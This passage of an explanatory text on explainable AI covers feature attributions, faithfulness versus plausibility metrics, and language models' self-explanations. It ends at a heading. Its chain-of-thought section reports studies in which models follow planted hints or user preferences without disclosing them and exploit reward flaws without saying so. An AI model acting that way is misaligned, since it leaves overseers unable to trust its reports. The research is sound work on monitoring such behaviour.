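A small example illustrates the idea of the proof. Two lenders each base their denial score only on loan size, and the score changes linearly between the sizes in the table. The baseline is an even mix of £20,000 and £40,000 loans.

| Loan size | Lender X | Lender Y |
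|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| £30,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £40,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Baseline average** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
| **Attribution for a £30,000 loan** | **0.1** | **0.1** |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for both lenders. An applicant can lower their denial score by asking for a larger loan from X or a smaller one from Y, but they can't work out from the attribution which lender they are dealing with. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two models can always have the same attribution but opposite behaviour near the input. They choose any behaviour near the input, then change the model's slopes further away until the baseline average produces the attribution they want. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the proof can use models that add up one function per feature.

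This theorem limits what a reader can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small list of intuitive properties at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attribution methods work better on models trained on real data, since a guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

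The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions do identify the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. More generally, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that explanations become informative when the user already knows that the model is simple or robust. The user can also skip attribution and run the model on many nearby inputs. If the score can't change faster than a rate L, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, then n random runs never raise a false alarm and catch a real effect with probability:

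1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

In one example by Bilodeau and colleagues, checking whether an image classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this kind of check works best for narrow questions.

### Fixing the question

If explanations differ because they answer different questions, disagreement should be harmless once someone has fixed the question. Han and colleagues take roughly this view: after the user specifies a neighbourhood, a best explanation exists for it. Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should report ten things:

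1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling of the values for display
3. the baseline
4. the value function, or the way the method alters inputs
5. the path, or the method of sampling subsets
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation check
9. at least one faithfulness metric and at least one stability metric
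10. known failure modes that could apply

When two attributions conflict, they recommend checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing value functions and baselines, then measuring the approximation error. The methods substantively disagree only if all of these match. A's two attributions make different comparisons, so they do not substantively disagree.

This advice is sound for researchers and would clear up many apparent contradictions in published work. It helps much less when the user hasn't decided exactly what to ask. Someone who asks "Why did you turn me down?" may want a way to get the loan, a list of everything that counted, or confirmation that the postcode played a part. A could learn from a complete checklist how the software computed each chart, but not which chart to use, and whoever makes that choice may have a stake in the answer.

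Both attributions may fail to answer a question even after it is specified. If A asks how to get the loan, neither list shows that the model would approve it only if both the missed payments and the flagged postcode were removed. Running the loan model on all eight combinations of the three features would show this without an attribution.

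## Plausibility, or why a convincing explanation may be false to the model

When two explanations of the same output conflict, people often choose the one that matches their intuition, as participants did in Krishna and colleagues' online study. Unlike faithfulness, which depends on how the model works, an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it seems to people, depends on who is judging it.

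An explanation can have either property without the other. The table shows this for heatmaps of image classifiers that label photographs of wolves.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The classifier recognises wolves by their heads, and the heatmap highlights the head. | The classifier relies on snow, but the heatmap highlights the head. |
| **Implausible** | The classifier relies on snow, and the heatmap highlights the snow. | The classifier recognises wolves by their heads, but the heatmap highlights a patch of sky. |

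*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that researchers trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. When it misclassified a husky as a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. That heatmap looks wrong to anyone who expects it to highlight the animal, but it correctly shows what the classifier used.

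The heatmaps were also useful. Before seeing them, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned the background as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards 25 did, although a few may just have noticed the snow when they looked at the photographs a second time.

A heatmap of the husky's head would have hidden the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a more serious example in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false to the model, which they think may be the worst case, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used.

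### Why looking at an explanation is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should keep human opinion out of faithfulness tests. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to produce similar text, but nothing guarantees that the text is true of the model.
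2. To judge faithfulness by looking, a person would need to know already how the model reached its output. Anyone who knew that would not need the explanation.
3. People who rate an explanation must therefore be comparing it with their own idea of a sensible reason, so their ratings measure plausibility.
4. Human-labelled answers, such as words that annotators marked as important, reflect the same ideas about what a model should do. But an explanation also has to account for outputs that the model gets wrong.
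5. Neither ratings nor human-labelled answers should therefore count as evidence of faithfulness.

The second step has exceptions, because people sometimes know enough about a model to judge an explanation against it. Anyone can read the loan formula, and the researchers who trained the snow classifier had good reason to expect it to use snow. But nobody can judge explanations this way for the large networks that most need explaining.

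Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, would slightly qualify the last step. Many attribution methods do not use human annotations, so if one highlights the words that annotators marked, the match may have come from the model. Agreement is then weak evidence of faithfulness. It is weaker still for images, because an edge detector can also find an object without using annotations or the model. Disagreement does not show that an attribution is unfaithful, since the model may be using words that no person would choose.

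Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same argument to tests of whether an explanation helps people perform a task. They imagine a heatmap that highlights random ordinary words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would get better at telling when to accept the model's answer. Yet the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model reached that answer.

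People can take part in a faithfulness test if their answers are checked against the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) count success at this task as evidence that the explanation is both faithful and understandable.

### Three assumptions behind faithfulness tests

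If human opinion can't set the standard for faithfulness, tests of it need another basis. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out for discussion without necessarily endorsing. Each assumption has counterexamples.

**The model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose everyone with missed payments lives in a flagged postcode, and nobody else does. A lender that checks only missed payments and a lender that checks only the postcode will make the same decision about every applicant, yet a faithful method should explain their decisions differently. The assumption can also fail for a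 single model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs when run twice on the same input.

**The prediction assumption** is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Many stability tests depend on this. Applicant A is a counterexample, because clearing the missed payments leaves the score at 0.9, but the postcode alone then accounts for the 0.6.

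Ju and colleagues make the same objection to an experiment on text models. The experimenters replaced fewer than 10% of the words in a sentence, on average, without changing the prediction. The rank correlation between the old and new attributions fell by more than 20%, so the experimenters concluded that Integrated Gradients and LIME were fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed even though its prediction did not. Even a model that chose between two answers at random would repeat its answer half the time.

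**The linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Tests that remove the highlighted features depend on it. The loan model violates this assumption because it joins missed payments and the postcode with an "or", so the effect of each depends on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that counterexamples like these will always exist, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful. This is more realistic, but it still requires a test, and the test will need an assumption of its own. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes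 faithfulness as an open validation problem, partly because different tests can give different results.

### Plausibility metrics with other names

EvalxNLP uses the name "plausibility" for metrics that compare an explanation with the words people highlighted. Image toolkits usually give similar metrics other names, and the description of Quantus on PyPI lists them under "localisation". *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) states the assumption behind two of these metrics, the pointing game and intersection over union: a good heatmap should highlight a region that overlaps the box a person drew.

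Suppose someone divides a photograph of a wolf into 100 equal squares, and an annotator's outline of the wolf covers 30 of them. Intersection over union (IoU) compares these with the 30 squares that have the largest attributions:

IoU = number of squares in both sets / number of squares in at least one set

The wolf covers 30 squares, and only 6 of the top 30 squares in the snow classifier's faithful heatmap fall on it. Together, the two sets cover 30 + 30 − 6 = 54 squares, so the IoU is 6/54 = 0.11. A false heatmap of the same classifier, with 27 of its top 30 squares on the wolf, gets 27/33 = 0.82. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) uses this version of IoU to compare the highlighted parts of a heart recording with its abnormal beats.

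The false heatmap scores higher on other localisation metrics too. Suppose also that squares on the wolf receive 15% of the total attribution in the faithful heatmap and 80% in the false one. Higher is better on every metric in the table.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithful heatmap | False heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Whether the square with the largest attribution is on the wolf | 0 | 1 |
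| IoU | Overlap between the top 30 squares and the wolf | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the top 30 squares that are on the wolf | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the total attribution that is on the wolf | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last two metrics come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). Both use only the heatmap and the outline, although their names suggest that they measure how accurately the heatmap describes the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method can raise its localisation scores by favouring the foreground, regardless of what the model does.

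Agreement with human-highlighted words has the same problem. If loan officers mark missed payments and low income as the reasons to refuse A, a rationale with those two features has an IoU of 1. A rationale with missed payments and the postcode has one feature in common with theirs out of three in total, so its IoU is 0.33. But the second rationale has the higher comprehensiveness, 0.6 against 0.2.

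Scores also depend on whether the software marks the object with a box or an exact outline. A box around a wolf usually includes some snow, so a heatmap of the snow can count as a hit. If the box fills 60% of the photograph, a pixel chosen at random has a 60% chance of a hit. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that Grad-CAM and a similar method scored best with boxes on convolutional networks and most vision transformers. When they used exact outlines instead, they concluded that these scores came mostly from the box test being too easy.

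Ties can also inflate the score. LIME and Kernel SHAP often give a whole segment of an image the same attribution, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can share the maximum. Quantus counts a hit if any of them is on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that picking one of the tied pixels at random removes most of these methods' advantage.

### When the model uses the wrong evidence

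A localisation metric rewards an explanation for highlighting the object, so a faithful explanation should score badly if the model relies on something else. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) tested a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives the pixel's exact contribution to a digit's score, so the explanation is perfectly faithful. This explanation scored 100% on the pointing game with boxes drawn around the digits.

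They then changed the weight of the top-left pixel so that it made the largest contribution and raised the scores of all ten digits equally. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exact, but the explanation's pointing game score fell to 0%.

A pixel that raises every digit's score equally doesn't affect which digit the model chooses, so someone asking why it chose 7 instead of 1 could arguably ignore that pixel. The same objection doesn't apply to the snow classifier, because the snow determines its answer.

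In another experiment, Wang and Wang made changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice, but that raised an untrained network's accuracy on them from 0.102% to 99.956%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for this network looked much worse than those for a trained one. But the untrained network had never learned what the objects look like, so the heatmaps may accurately show what it used to classify the photographs.

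Models also learn odd strategies that nobody planned. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. It gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence. A person would need the question, so annotators would probably mark words that relate to it. A faithful explanation of this model might give those words little weight and therefore score lower against their annotations.

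Dembinsky and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of human-annotated answers, and add that highlighting the centre of an image can score well. Metrics that compare an explanation with a supposedly correct answer are nevertheless the most common kind in their review, with 119 references. Some of these use synthetic data, where researchers may be better able to tell what the model relies on. If they have checked that a model uses the object, localisation can be a reasonable test of faithfulness.

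### Methods fitted to human intuition

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, criticize their own field for fitting explanation methods to human intuition. They describe papers that present attractive heatmaps to show that a model uses the same regions a person would, and treat this as a reason to trust it. In their view this is a category mistake, because an explanation should help people decide whether to trust a model, not persuade them to trust it. It also confuses the actual reasons for a decision with good reasons for it, which belong in a justification.

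Freiesleben and König deliberately name no offending papers, so their essay doesn't show how common the practice is. But a researcher could easily do it unintentionally, since trying ten versions of a method and publishing the one with the best-looking heatmaps selects for plausibility. Good-looking heatmaps can mislead, as the sharp pictures from guided backpropagation did when they hardly changed after Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network.

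The choice of model can have a similar effect. Networks designed to cope with noisy images tend to produce more plausible heatmaps. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested the faithfulness of such heatmaps by adding a faint copy of each one to its image and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. By this measure, the noise-resistant networks did not generally have more faithful explanations, although one type did when paired with the plain gradient.

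### When plausibility matters

A faithful explanation is no use to someone who can't understand it. Pinto and Paquette argue that people can make sense of an explanation only if it fits their intuitions, so a useful explanation must be both faithful and plausible. For example, they consider it nonsensical to explain a model's prediction that a student is disengaged by saying that the student did well on a problem.

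The snow classifier is a problem for this view. Snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, yet almost all the students understood the explanation. They needed to recognise the snow, but not to agree that it was a sensible thing to use. Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. An explanation can only provide that evidence if people understand it.

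A second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), argues that faithfulness is not enough. It examines text classifiers with two parts, where the first selects words from the text and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. The selected words are faithful in the sense that the second part receives no other input. But the first part could select words near the start of a review to signal "positive" and words near the end to signal "negative". A reader would look for the reason in the words' meaning and miss that their position determines the prediction.

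Researchers trained another model to guess a classifier's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, this model guessed correctly 59.7% of the time for one classifier and 62.8% for another, compared with 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried some information about the decisions, although this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

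Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as the remedy. People want to understand the decision, but a system that pursues plausibility is designed to convince them, even when the model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat this pursuit as an ethical issue. They want an explanation to mean what its readers naturally take it to mean.

Freiesleben and König sensibly argue that studies with people can show which explanation works best for a particular audience, but that deciding what counts as an explanation of the model is a conceptual question. On this approach, a lender would first rule out explanations that misdescribe its model, then test which of the others its applicants understand.

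### Whose expectations count

Plausibility tests can also measure plausibility poorly. Herrewijnen and colleagues make two criticisms, mainly about the explanations language models write for their own answers, but both also apply to attributions and rationales.

One problem is that plausibility tests ignore the raters' expertise. Technical vocabulary might convince a patient that an explanation of a diagnosis is sound, while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning. An average of their ratings would hide this difference, which matters a great deal if only doctors will use the system.

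The second criticism is that most tests compare an explanation with a single human answer, although people can have different, equally valid reasons. Annotators with different backgrounds and values may disagree about whether a text is hate speech and which words justify that label. For such tasks, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations and checking the metrics with subject experts.

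Annotators may not know their own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices after experimenters had secretly manipulated the outcomes. The words annotators highlight may therefore show what they consider a good reason for a label, rather than what led them to choose it.

The choice of annotators can reverse the ranking of two rationales. Suppose a housing adviser replaces the loan officers and, having seen many refusals from the flagged postcode, marks missed payments and the postcode as the reasons to refuse A. The IoU of the rationale naming those two features rises from 0.33 to 1, and the IoU of the one naming missed payments and low income falls from 1 to 0.33, although neither the model nor the rationales have changed.

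## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can write its own account of why it gave an answer, called a self-explanation. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "deny". Assume that the model's probability of writing "deny" always matches the old denial score, so A's is still 0.9. When the loan officer asks why it turned A down, the model writes that A has missed payments and a low income.

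A procedure outside the model computes an attribution from the model's behaviour. The Shapley method gives the postcode 0.3 because of how the score changed when the method switched the postcode on. A self-explanation has no such link to the model's behaviour. The model generates it one word at a time, with the same process that produced "deny", and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this process has no access to information about how the model reached its answer. The sentence about missed payments may be true of the model or may just resemble what loan officers usually write. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so a self-explanation is likely to match what its reader already believes.

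### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations in ordinary prose from chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A language model computes each new word from the text so far, so a chain of thought can influence the answer, but reasons written after the answer cannot. The request for reasons can still affect the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model to explain itself changes how accurate its answers are.

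*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a chain of thought can be faithful. It is faithful in the explanatory sense if it reflects what drove the decision, and in the causal sense if the answer depends on the written reasoning. Suppose A's flagged postcode leads the model to write several sentences about missed payments, and those sentences lead it to write "deny". The reasoning is faithful in the causal sense because the answer depends on it, but not in the explanatory sense because it leaves out the postcode.

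### Planting a hint

The most common test looks for omissions like this one by adding a known influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to B.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The researchers know one real cause of the new answer because they put it there. The test does not identify other causes, and a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it affected the answer, would get a perfect score.

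In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularised a test of whether models disclose the hints they follow. They found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint in a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The disclosure rate was often below 20%, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the gains soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward didn't disclose doing so either. The researchers concluded that reading a model's reasoning can catch some bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

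Some newer models do much better. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a faithfulness rate of 84.9%, the second highest in the comparison. OLMo-3-7B-Think came tenth with 56.9%, although its reasoning was about four times as long. The study found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and 0.0% of its final answers.

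Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, using hints about the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. The hint appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as the output of an email search. The preference is either stated in a summary or left for the model to infer from raw material.

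They also ask for more than a mention, because reasoning can note a preference without recording any decision to follow it. They count how often the reasoning states an intention to tailor the answer:

Verbalized commitment rate = answers that follow the preference and whose reasoning states this intention / all answers that follow the preference

Unverbalized adoption rate = share of all answers that follow the preference × (1 − verbalized commitment rate)

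If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 20 of those, the share of preference-following answers that state the intention is 20/50 = 0.4. The share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the intention is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

All 15 models had a lower commitment rate when the preference came from a tool than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also had a lower rate when they had to infer the preference. Unverbalized adoption was higher for tools than for user messages in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. This matters for a lender whose model looks up applicants' records, because the model's reasoning is less likely to disclose an influence that came from a lookup than one in the user's message.

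Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in adoption between tools and messages on seven models and widened it on four. On the Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often adopted preferences from the user's message without saying so, so the smaller gap is hardly an improvement.

GPT-OSS did well in *Lie to Me*, but Gema and colleagues found that it often followed preferences and seldom stated an intention to do so. The two studies used different hints and different standards, so neither rate is a general measure of the model's honesty. The rates also depend on the language model that grades the reasoning. A second grader gave every model a higher commitment rate but reproduced the main comparisons, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact rates. These 15 models include none of the closed models from Anthropic,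 OpenAI or Google, whose rates could be quite different.

### Altering or cutting the reasoning

Tests of causal faithfulness change the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, use four versions:

- early answering: keep only the first third of the reasoning
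- filler tokens: replace every character with a dot
- adding mistakes: replace one word with its opposite
- paraphrasing: rewrite the first three quarters and let the model finish

The model then answers from the altered text, and the simplest score is the change in its confidence:

Reliance = probability of the original answer with the original reasoning − its probability with the altered reasoning

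If the probability of "deny" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reliance is 0.6. If the probability stays at 0.9, the model's answer didn't depend on the part that changed.

Lanham and colleagues found that models varied widely in how much they relied on their reasoning, and that larger, more capable models seemed to rely on it less. Size may not be the main cause. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes later research in which models relied on their reasoning more when problems needed more computation and when developers had trained them specifically to reason.

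Resck and colleagues found something similar when they asked four small open-weight models the same questions in eight languages. On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake in the written reasoning affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. Their explanation is that the models could often recall the answer in English, so they ignored the mistake, but had to depend on the written reasoning in Yoruba. Among the knowledge questions that could be compared across the two languages, the mistake changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, the counts were much closer, at 73 for Yoruba and 40 for English. The Yoruba results are less certain because only 35% of the models' outputs in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in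 English.

Reasoning can therefore be correct even when the model relies on it little. A model may recall a fact and then write out a correct argument for it that played no part in the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research showing that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and other research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. Reasoning about a hard calculation is thus probably better evidence of how the model reached its answer than reasoning about a loan application that the model could classify without it.

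High reliance isn't enough either. As Resck and colleagues point out, reasoning can drive an answer without mentioning the hint that shaped it.

### Asking for the smallest change

Reasons that come after the answer need a different test, because altering them can't affect an answer the model has already given. Researchers can ask for a counterfactual instead, which makes a prediction they can check. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, do this in three stages:

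1. The model classifies a text.
2. The model edits the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change.
3. The model classifies the edited text.

Flip rate = number of edits that change the answer / number of edits

Here are three edits that the lender's model might propose for A:

| Proposed edit | New denial score | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove missed payments | 0.9 | No |
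| Remove missed payments and the flagged postcode | 0.3 | Yes |
| Remove missed payments, the flagged postcode and low income | 0.1 | Yes |

The first edit fails, which shows that the model's account of its own decision was wrong. The other two count as successes, although the third changes more than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original text each edit preserves. This doesn't prove that an edit is the smallest possible, since nobody can try every alternative wording.

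The researchers tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models therefore explained themselves better on this test, whereas the larger models that Lanham and colleagues studied seemed less faithful. The two results are compatible, because a model can predict the effect of an edit without having relied on any written reasoning.

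Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name its key reasons before editing the text. This made the edits smaller. It also made the explanations more plausible, since the edits overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked, but less faithful, since the flip rate fell.

### Two metrics for the same explanation

Attribution metrics often conflict, and metrics for self-explanations do too. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two of them to the same explanations from four language models. One averages three scores:

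- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model derives from it
- whether the model's answer changes when the explanation supports a different one
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the researchers remove important words from the question

The other metric makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the model the question with the edited explanation. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

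On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the metrics disagreed 48.3% of the time about whether an explanation was faithful, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-70B. The average over six datasets was 50.4%.

Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of threshold. The first metric gives a score from 0 to 1, which Dhaini and colleagues converted to a yes or no using each dataset's 75th percentile as the threshold. An explanation's label therefore depends on how the others in its dataset scored, and a different threshold would give a different rate of disagreement.

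The second metric also has a weakness. If a model changes its answer when given an edited explanation, the edited text influenced its answer, but this doesn't show that the original explanation described how the model reached its first answer. The two metrics often disagree, so a lender that used only one to approve its model's explanations might have rejected them under the other.

### Self-reports that follow the wording

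Language models also describe their own state, for example by rating how confident or frustrated they are. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around the model changes. Szeider gave four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) a data-entry task that was impossible because the system rejected every submission. With each action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7.

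The models could also use a tool that was described as resetting their "internal processing state" but only returned a message. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model. The soothing description produced the full drop even when the tool's message was neutral. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even after Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on the task.

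The ratings might still be faithful in one sense, because the description could have changed something inside the model that the ratings then tracked. Szeider accepts this but points out that they would still be a poor guide to progress on the task. His test concerns reports of a state, not reasons for an answer, so it can't show whether the model's account of A's denial is true. It does suggest caution about a model's stated confidence in the denial, since the prompt's wording might affect that too.

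### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't by default disclose what influenced their answers, developers can try rewarding them for doing so. Cheah and colleagues insert a word or phrase into a question and check whether the answer changes. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan stays late "secretly", the model might instead answer that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and omit it otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for explanations that meet this standard.

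Cheah and colleagues measure the result with the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. For 100 insertions, the counts might look like this:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 16 | 4 |
| Word made no difference | 8 | 72 |

The correlation is 0.66. A model that mentioned every word, or none, would score 0, so this measure avoids the hint test's problem with indiscriminate disclosure.

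Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664 in two models with about 8 billion parameters each, and to 0.691 on a dataset that Cheah and colleagues kept out of training. They also trained the models on a simpler task, predicting whether a word had changed their answer. The models learned to do this well but still struggled to mention the influential words in their explanations, so detecting an influence and disclosing it are evidently separate skills.

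Training on one kind of insertion helped little with another. When Cheah and colleagues trained models on random words and tested them on statements of the user's opinion, Llama improved somewhat and Qwen did not. A lender therefore couldn't assume that such training would make its model disclose the effect of a postcode.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) train on a wider range of causes. Their software searches ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused most of the errors.

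The researchers used thousands of these experiments to train two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved, even on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answer to a hint rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviour, the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained model would do, but misled strong ones because the specific predictions in the explanations were often wrong.

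In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model has inside information about itself. They trained one model on data about its own behaviour and a second model on the same data about the first. The second model predicted the first's behaviour as well as the first did, so they found no sign of inside information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that self-explanations helped a separate model predict the behaviour of every model tested, and that they contain information an outside observer can't get.

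The two studies disagree about whether a model's explanations of itself draw on inside information, but not necessarily about whether those explanations are useful. An explanation can help people predict a model's behavior even if another model could have written it. The loan officer needs an explanation that correctly predicts what happens to A's next application.

### Arguments for people to assess

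Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's self-explanation as a set of arguments to assess, rather than as a record of how the model reached its answer. In their medical example, the model presents evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. A doctor can check whether a test result supports a diagnosis without knowing what happened inside the model.

Yet they also concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and say that usefulness complements faithfulness rather than replacing it. Whether this undermines the proposal depends on what the reader will do with the explanation.

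A loan officer deciding applicant A's case can check the claim about missed payments against A's payment record and the default rates of similar borrowers. If the argument holds up, the officer can use it even if the model actually wrote "deny" because of the postcode. But A can't rely on it to get approved, because the model will still deny the loan after A clears the missed payments. A needs the explanation to predict what the model will do, and an explanation that misstates the model's reason gives no grounds for that prediction.

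The concession is therefore compatible with the officer's use but not with A's. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that self-explanations could help people audit and contest decisions that a model makes on its own. This suggestion conflicts with their concession, because an auditor needs to know what actually influenced the decision. They recommend safeguards such as a verification step and say that self-explanations alone are not enough when the stakes are high. But verification would require a reliable test of faithfulness, and they argue that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations.

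Even the officer's use has a risk. Because of A's postcode, the model could give three sound arguments for denial and only one weak argument for approval. The officer could check each argument, find nothing wrong, and still get a one-sided view of the case. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They propose having the model give arguments instead of a final decision. This should help, as should asking several models to argue different sides, but neither guarantees a fair selection of arguments. The officer could test for this particular bias by resubmitting A's application with an unflagged postcode and comparing the two sets of arguments.

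## Explaining a process and justifying a decision

A loan officer can find a sound argument for denying applicant A even if that argument played no part in the model's answer. Conversely, a completely true account of how a program reached its answer can give no reason to accept that answer. AI researchers ran into this problem decades ago with expert systems, programs that gave advice by following rules written by people.

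### A drug program that could not defend its advice

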